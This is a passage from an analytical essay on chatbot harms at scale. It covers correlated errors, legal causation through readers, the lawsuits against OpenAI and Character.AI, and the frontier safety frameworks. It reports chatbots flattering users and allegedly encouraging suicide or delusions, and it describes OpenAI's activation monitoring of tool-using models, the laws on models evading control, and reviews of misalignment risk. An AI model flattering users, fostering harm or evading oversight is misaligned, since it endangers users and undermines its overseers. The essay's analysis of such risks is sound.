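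Amodei's statement and the reports of over-reliance could both be true. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts an incident as overreliance when people depend on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. People can do that even if they approve every step. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers working around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each target, and five would have about seven. Even half an hour is of little use to an officer who can only consult the same outdated intelligence as the system. That intelligence could also have misled people working without AI, so the case shows why human approval may fail as a safeguard, but not that AI caused the failure here.

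### Rare harms among a billion users

A harm that affects one user in a million each week is too rare for any doctor or teacher to notice. Among a billion users, it happens 1,000 times a week, or 52,000 times a year. Sharma and colleagues similarly estimate from their own results that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

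The strict estimate from Astral Codex Ten, one new case of psychosis a year per 100,000 people, would mean 9,000 cases a year if it held among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received potentially harmful advice at least once if the researchers had not blocked it. At that rate, a million such conversations would expose about 9,600 people.

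Having more users also multiplies a chatbot's benefits, such as persuading people to see a doctor in time, so a high count of people harmed doesn't by itself show that a product does more harm than good. But small reductions in risk matter more when a product has more users. If a company with a billion weekly users lowers a one-in-a-million weekly risk by a tenth, it spares 100 people a week.

### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

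Scale also matters because so many people consult the same adviser. Ten thousand patients who ask 10,000 doctors will hear various mistakes, but if they all ask one chatbot, they may hear the same one. Suppose that each of N people has a probability p of being misled, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ, which is 0 if their advisers err independently and 1 if they all err together. The variance of the number misled has two parts. The individuals contribute Np(1 − p), and the pairs contribute N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the share of people misled:

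variance = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With p = 1% and N = 10,000, an average of 100 people are misled whatever the correlation, but the spread around that average, measured by the standard deviation, varies greatly with the correlation.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the share misled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 1.0 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 3.1 percentage points |
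| 1 | 10 percentage points |

With independent advisers, the number of people misled out of 10,000 nearly always falls between 70 and 130. If the advisers all share a single error, there is a 99% chance that nobody is misled and a 1% chance that everyone is. Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes the spread ten times as wide as it is with independent advisers. Adding more people doesn't help much, because independent errors average out but the variance in the share misled that comes from the correlation stays the same.

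If 10,000 people each lose £50 to bad advice, the total loss is the same whether it happens in one week or over several years. But timing matters when harms make one another worse. For example, a region's hospitals can treat 100 people who wrongly stopped taking a heart medicine, but not 10,000 in the same week.

The correlation for a chatbot lies between the extremes. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Human advisers aren't independent either, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and sometimes make the same mistakes. The correlation is probably higher for a chatbot than for a profession, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

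### Correcting one system for everyone

A company that runs a shared model can also correct it for everyone at once by replacing it overnight, whereas changing the habits of 10,000 doctors takes years. OpenAI estimates that one update to ChatGPT in 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance by 65% to 80%. Much simpler measures may reduce flattery. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues could modify models to flatter less, and that even having a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

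This is an advantage over human advisers, and it considerably weakens the case against a shared system. But it depends on people agreeing about what a correct answer is. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An update can also spread a new fault as quickly as it removes an old one. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI fixed this by withdrawing that version. People who run downloaded copies of a model get neither new faults nor fixes unless they install the new version.

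Above all, somebody has to notice a fault before the company can fix it. Users complain when a chatbot insults them, but they give higher ratings to one that wrongly tells them they are right. A fault that misleads 1,000 people a week will mislead about 4,000 if the company fixes it after a month, and more than 100,000 if it goes unnoticed for two years.

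## Who is responsible when the harm passes through a reader

If a faulty chatbot misleads 100,000 people before anyone notices, its company can still point out that each of them chose to follow the advice. This reader-responsibility claim rests on a respectable principle. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the standard work on the subject, H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people tracing a harm back to its cause normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. Suppose a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames to the forest, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying down and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it.

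### When a reader's choice does not break the chain

The stranger knew what he was doing and acted freely. Readers often lack that knowledge or freedom. Someone who acts on a lie, or on a trusted adviser's honest mistake, is not informed. A young child, or an adult having a psychotic episode, may not be choosing freely. In these cases the earlier party can be responsible for the harm even though someone else completed it.

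Sometimes even another person's fully free act doesn't excuse the earlier party, because guarding against that act was the earlier party's job. In the English case of Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The Court of Appeal made the decorator pay because theft was the kind of risk that made it careless to leave the door unlocked.

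People who knowingly help a wrongdoer are also responsible. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish argued in 1985 that criminal law needs a separate doctrine of complicity because a helper does not, strictly speaking, cause another person's free act. A getaway driver, for example, is guilty without having caused the robbery. Philosophers disagree about whether a helper must make a difference to be responsible. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds that intentionally taking part in a wrong is enough, even if the help made no difference. John Gardner argued in 2007 that an accomplice must contribute causally to what the wrongdoer does.

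A chatbot company is usually more like the decorator than the getaway driver, since it has no wish to take part in its users' crimes or injuries. OpenAI cannot know which users will be in danger, but it can foresee from its own estimates that some suicidal people will use the product. It is therefore fair to ask whether the company took reasonable care, whatever those people then decide.

### Harm by words before chatbots

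Courts dealt with harmful words long before chatbots. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people consulted an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. Because the book had misinformed them, their choice to eat the mushrooms was not an informed one and did not break the chain of causation. The federal appeals court still ruled against them, holding that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

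In Commonwealth v. Carter, a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for conduct that consisted almost entirely of words. Michelle Carter was 17 when she urged her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, who was 18, to end his life. The judge found that Roy had broken off the attempt, that Carter told him by phone to resume it, and that she then did nothing to get help. He based the conviction on these findings rather than on her many text messages, and reasoned that Roy had caused his own actions until he stopped. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected her free-speech defence.

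These results are roughly the reverse of what the reader-responsibility claim predicts. The publisher won although the mushroom eaters did not know what they were choosing, and Carter went to jail although Roy knew what he was doing. The cases differ mainly in the relationship between speaker and reader. Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was about to do, whereas Putnam sold the same pages to thousands of strangers. A chatbot responds to one person's situation, as Carter did, but the company that made it usually knows no more about that person than Putnam knew about its readers.

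The company may know more if its software monitors conversations. Adam Raine's parents, whose lawsuit against OpenAI is described below, allege that the company's systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. If they are right, it is unclear what a company is obliged to do when its software flags a message but no employee has read the flag.

### What plaintiffs allege and what courts have decided

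Megan Garcia brought the first of the prominent chatbot cases, Garcia v. Character Technologies, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed the app to manipulate users like her son, with a program that presented itself as a real person and even a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The defendants argued, among other things, that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as free speech.

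In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful death claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contain no admission of liability.

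Raine v. OpenAI is still in progress. Matthew and Maria Raine's son Adam, who was 16, started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of their complaint. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

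No court has yet decided between these accounts. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, so that one judge could manage their shared questions (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs' motion covers eight of the cases, five of which concern deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Three of the five people who died were adults. The adults' families cannot rely on immaturity, so they are more likely to need evidence of illness, deception, or a failure to guard against a foreseeable danger.

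Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, died in 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California that October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping their daughter alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. They say she reduced her dose to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested whether this contributed to her death. OpenAI's defence will probably depend on what her doctors had told her and whether ChatGPT advised her to consult them. As reported, though, she was a patient who followed bad advice. If she believed the schedule was safe, her decision to follow it was no more informed than the mushroom eaters'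 decision to eat their meal.

Sometimes the victim never used the chatbot. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone. Because the gunman was a third party who acted deliberately, a claim like hers depends heavily on whether the company could have foreseen the danger.

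### Lawsuits about what the company promised

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly allege that the company told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers worked on. The alleged harms range from encouraging delusions and suicide to giving poor tax advice. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so not all of the claims concern text.

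OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it will keep improving its safeguards, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). It also said that no system is perfect, according to Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026). The suits are too recent for any court to have ruled on them.

These claims largely avoid the problem of the reader's choice. A state can usually penalise a company for deceiving customers about safety without proving that the deception led to a particular death. Whether the company misled them depends on what it said and knew. The reader's choice matters again if the states want damages for specific injuries. Xinhua reports that they are seeking damages, as well as penalties and court orders to change ChatGPT. Florida made a more direct claim in June, suing OpenAI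 on the theory that ChatGPT is a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

### Product or speech

Plaintiffs call chatbots products because makers of products owe a duty to their users, while people who talk to someone often owe none. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), California's supreme court held that pastors who were not licensed therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled. Under strict liability for defective products, a victim also need not prove that the maker was careless. The usual reason is that a supplier can remove defects and spread the cost of injuries through prices and insurance. Tech Policy Press traces this argument into recent litigation over Snapchat.

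Defendants prefer to call the output speech. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Character Technologies cited many decisions in which courts threw out claims over harmful media, including some where a minor had died. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. If American courts accept these arguments, most claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the strict test for incitement, which requires speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

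Conway did not accept it, at least at that stage. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that she said the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. In its account of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis of the constitutional question cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Both criticisms have some force, because one trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts and the case settled before a higher court reviewed it.

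Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. This distinction is easy to apply in clear cases. Failing to check users' ages is the same defect whatever the app's characters talk about, and a false sentence about a mushroom is plainly expression. Flattery is harder to classify because each flattering reply expresses an opinion, but the company's training made such replies common, and training is part of the design. A plaintiff might therefore do better to challenge the pattern across millions of replies than any single sentence.

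Winter, the mushroom case, is a greater obstacle to the epilepsy suit, because the alleged harm came from the content of the advice. Wan's parents could reply that a schedule written for one patient is more like a prescription than an encyclopedia. They could also find some support in the Winter decision. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which they compared to a compass and which earlier courts had treated as products. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed for.

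The European Union draws a similar line in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, but its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot is software whose output is information, so European courts will have to decide whether the directive covers its answers.

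### What would make a chatbot defective

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. California courts allow a second test, based on whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible.

Both tests are awkward to apply to a program that can answer the same question differently each time. Its design should be judged by how often dangerous replies occur and whether a reasonable change would have made them rarer without making the product much less useful. One terrible reply doesn't prove that the design is bad, since any system that produces billions of replies will produce some terrible ones. The design can also be defective even if the program gives 100 good replies, just as a car's defective brakes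 can work 100 times.

A court considering a safer design therefore needs a comparison of two versions of a chatbot, as in the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but the safer version has to be one that a company could realistically sell.

### Proving that the words caused the harm

No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether a chatbot's words caused a death. In April, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions, continue its case. The judge decided only that a parallel lawsuit in state court should not block the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

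In California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, which means it contributed more than trivially but need not have been the only cause. A history of suicidal thoughts therefore doesn't defeat the Raines' claim, because someone already at risk can be pushed further. But conduct generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, and the history gives OpenAI evidence that it might have.

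California's older rule on suicide closely follows Hart and Honoré. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), an appeals court held that when a defendant was merely negligent, a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person understood the act and could have resisted the impulse. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Courts may not apply this rule to claims about defective products. If they do, the families will have to present evidence about whether the person who died could have resisted the impulse, which is very hard to prove.

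OpenAI's argument about earlier risks may be weaker in the case of Mathias Habib, who died at 15. His family alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. The absence of another known cause makes the chatbot's influence more plausible but doesn't prove it, since teenagers can hide distress from their parents and the police.

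Statistics about all users will rarely settle an individual case. If a system raises the rate of some harm from q₀ to q₁, and there is no other way to tell the cases apart, the probability that it caused a given user's injury is at least

(q₁ − q₀) / q₁

In the earlier example, 1.2 in a million users suffer a serious harm with a system, and 1.0 in a million would have suffered it anyway. The probability that the system caused a given injured user's harm is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, though it could be higher because the system may have saved some people while harming others. A civil court asks whether causation is more likely than not, and the result of this formula exceeds 50% only when the system more than doubles the rate of harm. On these figures alone, each of the 120 injured users would lose their case, although the system harmed at least 20 of them.

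Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot have an advantage over most others who sue over harm from a text, because the conversation leaves a record and reading a book does not. The record may show what the person intended at the start and how that changed, or what they said they would do next. But it can help either side, and both sides in Raine rely on the same chats.

### A decision the person "would not have otherwise taken"

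The European Union has written a causal test into Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which bans certain manipulative systems outright. For the ban to apply:

1. the system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
2. these must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
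3. people must as a result take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken"; and
4. that decision must cause significant harm to them or to someone else, or be reasonably likely to.

The ban limits the claim that the reader is responsible, in the way Hart and Honoré would suggest. A manipulated person has still made a decision, but the law disregards that decision because the manipulation impaired the judgment behind it. The ban also covers harm to third parties, and harm that is likely but hasn't happened yet.

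The article would not cover many of the harms at issue in the American lawsuits. A chatbot that confidently gives a patient the wrong schedule may cause her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, but an honest error is not a manipulative technique. Flattery might be one, but a company could say that it only trained its model on ratings and never purposefully flattered anyone. A regulator could answer that the article covers effects as well as aims, but that wording refers to the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" still applies to the technique.

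The third condition is difficult because nobody observes the decision a person would otherwise have taken. It is also unclear whether the comparison is with no chatbot at all or with the same chatbot without the manipulation, though the wording suggests the latter. That is easier to test, because a company or regulator can randomly assign people to the two versions. If 12% of users make a ruinous investment with the manipulative version and 10% with the other, the manipulation changed the decisions of at least two users in every hundred. The experiment won't identify those users. A regulator could argue that it doesn't need to identify them, because the ban also covers groups of people, but someone seeking compensation would need to show that they were one of them.

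The test also treats a decision as something a person either makes or doesn't. But a man who would have left his job next year may leave it this week because a chatbot frightened him. Whether that is a different decision or the same one made sooner depends on how one describes it.

### Sharing responsibility

In its answer in Raine, OpenAI also blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including breaches of its terms of use. A jury could agree that a user was partly at fault and still hold the company liable, because California lets juries divide fault by percentage, in claims about defective products as well as negligence. If a jury valued a loss at $2 million and put 30% of the fault on the user, the company would owe $1.4 million. A child's share is likely to be smaller than an adult's, because courts generally compare a child's conduct with what they would expect from others of the same age.

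Europe's new directive works similarly. Courts may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault, but a third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the product was sound, that the system's words made no difference to the outcome, or that the user shares the fault.

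Juries use percentages because they have to divide a sum of money, but blame itself doesn't have to add up to 100%. The thief who took the jewellery was fully guilty of theft, but that didn't excuse the decorator who had left the door unlocked. Similarly, even if a reader acts very badly on what a chatbot tells them, we still need to ask whether the developer took reasonable care.

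## How much safety effort a text-only system warrants

Reasonable care doesn't mean taking every possible precaution. Engineers who spend a month on one product's safety can't spend it on another's, and most safeguards also get in the way of people who mean no harm. Effort on a system is *proportionate* if its developer keeps spending until the next unit would do less good there than elsewhere:

value of the next unit of effort = harm prevented − benefits lost

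Safety measures can lead to refused answers, delays and products that people never get to use. Refusals can also injure people. Suppose a crude filter blocks 5,000 of a chatbot's answers about medicines, 10 of which would have led to an injury. If one in 100 of the other blocked users suffers a similar injury because they got no answer, the filter prevents 10 injuries and causes about 50. A more precise filter that blocked 500 answers, including nine of the dangerous ones, would prevent nine injuries and cause about five.

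The rule concerns the next unit of effort, so the total harm a system does isn't enough to determine how much effort it warrants. One system might do a great deal of harm that nobody knows how to reduce, while another might have a mild fault that would take an afternoon to fix.

### Where the effort might go

Smith argued on Noahpinion that the effort should go outside the AI industry, into securing weapons and their chains of command. The same approach works for smaller dangers than he had in mind. A bank that delays large transfers to new payees by a day protects its customers from fraudulent emails, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. But for many ordinary harms, there is no outside safeguard to strengthen. For example, no institution stands between a chatbot and a woman who asks it whether to leave her husband.

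Kenton and colleagues would start safety work with text-only systems, partly because these seemed easier to control. They also thought a system that uses ordinary language might explain itself more intelligibly than a robot could, provided it had some incentive to do so truthfully. Although agents are now on sale, a chat window is still a comparatively safe place to test whether a training method makes a model honest. The same model often runs as both a chatbot and an agent, so a fix made for one can also help the other, and developers should count the harm it prevents in both when judging its value.

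Others would base safety effort on a system's tools and permissions, with most of it going to systems that can move money, run code or operate machinery. Mistakes by these systems can take effect before anyone can object. Mitchell and colleagues' scale of control supports this view, as does the principle of least privilege that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But on its own, this approach would neglect harms that text can cause through its readers alone, such as those from flattery or correct instructions for making a weapon.

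These proposals are partly for different people to carry out. A defence ministry can secure its missiles and a chatbot company can retrain its chatbot, but neither can do the other's job. The company still has to divide its safety effort between its products.

### One model deployed in three ways

Suppose that a company offers one model as a chatbot without tools, offers it again as an agent that can make payments, and then publishes the weights. Count only serious financial losses, including those of people who never used the model but lost money to someone who did. Losses with and without the system may differ in size, so the added-harm formula needs its longer form:

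added harm = N × (q₁S₁ − q₀S₀)

All the figures below are invented, and cover one year.

| | Chatbot without tools | Agent with tools | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 100 million | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Losses per million users with the system (q₁) | 12 | 60 | 400 |
| Average loss with the system (S₁) | £10,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 |
| Losses per million users without it (q₀) | 10 | 10 | 200 |
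| Average loss without it (S₀) | £10,000 | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| Total losses with the system | £12 million | £12 million | £10 million |
| Total losses without it | £10 million | £0.5 million | £5 million |
| Added harm | £2 million | £11.5 million | £5 million |

The agent has fewer users than the chatbot, but its mistakes move money before anyone checks them, so losses are more frequent and larger. A higher proportion of the people who download the weights are fraudsters. They would have defrauded some victims anyway, which raises q₀ as well as q₁. They can also adapt the model for fraud. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, points out that someone could train a model for phishing much as developers train chatbots to give replies people prefer.

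Better training that lowered q₁ by a tenth would save £1.2 million a year for either the chatbot or the agent, even though the agent adds nearly six times as much harm. The saving is a tenth of N × q₁ × S₁, which doesn't depend on the baseline. The company needs the baseline to decide whether to offer a product at all, but not to decide whether an improvement to it is worth making. Even a chatbot that adds no harm can therefore warrant more safety work, which is a serious problem for the argument that text is a low priority because it makes little difference.

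Limiting the agent's permissions changes what the company should do first. Suppose the company makes the agent ask for confirmation before any large payment, which cuts the average loss to £4,000 and saves £10.8 million. If the confirmations take £1 worth of each user's time a year, the net gain is still £5.8 million, so the company should do this first. The agent's remaining losses are then £1.2 million, and better training would save only £120,000 of them, compared with £1.2 million in the chatbot, so the next unit of effort should go to text.

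The chatbot has no payment limit to adjust. A warning that took up £1 worth of each user's time would cost £100 million across its 100 million users, more than eight times all the losses in its column. In a popular chatbot, improvements that most users barely notice, such as more accurate answers and less flattery, are therefore much better value than safeguards that interrupt people.

Once the weights are public, the developer can't impose a payment limit or close a fraudster's account. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how Google manages severe risks, warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard trained into a model or deployed with it. The useful work therefore comes before release, when the developer can test what the model does after someone has trained away its refusals and connected it to tools, and then decide whether to publish it.

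Averages like these can also miss the worst outcomes. A one in 100,000 yearly chance of a £1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of £10 million a year, about as much as any total in the table. Nobody can estimate such a chance reliably, which is a reason for developers to set separate limits for severe harm, as the largest companies do.

### Safeguards that follow tools

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's costliest new safeguard, a monitoring system that depends on whether a model is using tools. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

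The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its stronger Astra models, it extended the rule to every use that involves tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. If 30% of a company's work involved tools, monitoring only that part would add 6% to its total computing use, while monitoring everything would add 20%. It is therefore reasonable to monitor only the work that involves tools, as long as a method that needs less computing power covers the rest.

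OpenAI also considers tools when it rates a model's capabilities. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". Astra was the first model to reach "Critical" for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating describes what the model could do with tools, so it would stay the same for a customer who had only a chat window.

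A text-only system could reach the top tier for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. That tier covers a model that can be connected to equipment and make a biological threat without human help. It also covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which a chatbot might do through advice alone.

### Thresholds for manipulation

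Google has set a threshold for manipulation, which a model can do without tools. In the April 2026 version of its framework, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of Google's attempt to measure how close its models are to the threshold.

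Google recommends less demanding security for models at this threshold than for those that could fully automate its AI research. It reasons that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so security measures that greatly hindered innovation would not be justified. This proportionality argument is more convincing for a propaganda campaign, which journalists and rival parties may expose, than for private conversations that nobody else sees.

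Google uses two baselines. It defines the additional harm at the threshold relative to a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider which other models are publicly available. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Each company's model may add little risk in this sense even if all of them together add much more. Google acknowledges part of this problem, writing that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. In one of its tiers for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI avoids the problem by comparing help for novices with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

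The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and left it to usage rules and monitoring after release. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach and might no longer treat persuasion as a core risk.

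OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to satisfy European rules. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than tests beforehand.

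Monitoring suits organised influence campaigns, because many accounts pushing one message leave a pattern that a single test conversation wouldn't contain. It is less suited to harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself. If a chatbot frightens lonely users into staying online, each conversation may look ordinary and nobody may complain. Akbulut and colleagues argue for measuring manipulative behaviour before release, partly because developers can observe it reliably then. But in their results, more manipulative tactics did not reliably mean more influence, which limits what such a test can show. A developer that publishes a model's weights has little choice but to test before release, because it can't monitor strangers' computers.

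Both companies also decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, call this arguably the hardest step in managing AI risk because it combines technical and moral judgment. They argue that neither a company's safety team nor its managers should make the moral part of the decision alone. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of Google's changes but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

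### What the laws cover

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns models that pose "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever it is later connected to, so a model without tools isn't exempt. The Code names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who follow the Code must also consider a model's access to tools, the degree of human oversight and the number of users.

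California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These tests don't depend on tools either. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does distinguish between kinds of harm, however. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model:

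1. gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

A text-only system could easily meet the condition about weapons, while the other two fit agents better. Manipulation isn't on the list.

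The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This exclusion resembles Smith's argument about the library. The definition doesn't specify whether "accessible" means that the information exists somewhere or that the person who asked could have found it.

Requiring a single incident leaves out most of the harm that chatbots might do in ordinary use. Carlini considers it entirely plausible that AI mistakes will do a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. At a few dollars per person, that harm would fall outside the definition however large the total became. Another California law, SB 243, addresses some conversational harms by requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

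New York and Illinois also select developers largely by size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These duties apply to a large company even if it sells its model only as a chatbot. The laws generally wouldn't cover a small company that connects somebody else's model to a payment system, even though that company decides to give the model access to money.

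### Safe because it is weak, or because it is confined

How long a system can go with little safety work depends on why people judged it safe. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, its new language model. Carlini attended for Google, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He says GPT-2 harmed no one, but he now thinks that it was harmless only because it was incompetent, and that the people who worried about its successors had a better argument than he did. The outcome matched his prediction, so it gave him no reason to notice the mistake in his reasoning.

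A judgment based on weakness expires as models improve. If ability doubles every d months, and danger begins at r times the present ability, the margin lasts

d × log₂ r months

If ability doubles every six months and the danger point is four times the present level, models would reach it in 12 months, and a developer who tested once a year would have no time left to respond. A judgment about how much safety effort a model warrants can also become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people keep finding better ways to get work out of it. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound.

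Much of the reassurance about today's strongest models is based on their limited capabilities. Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, after calling it very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

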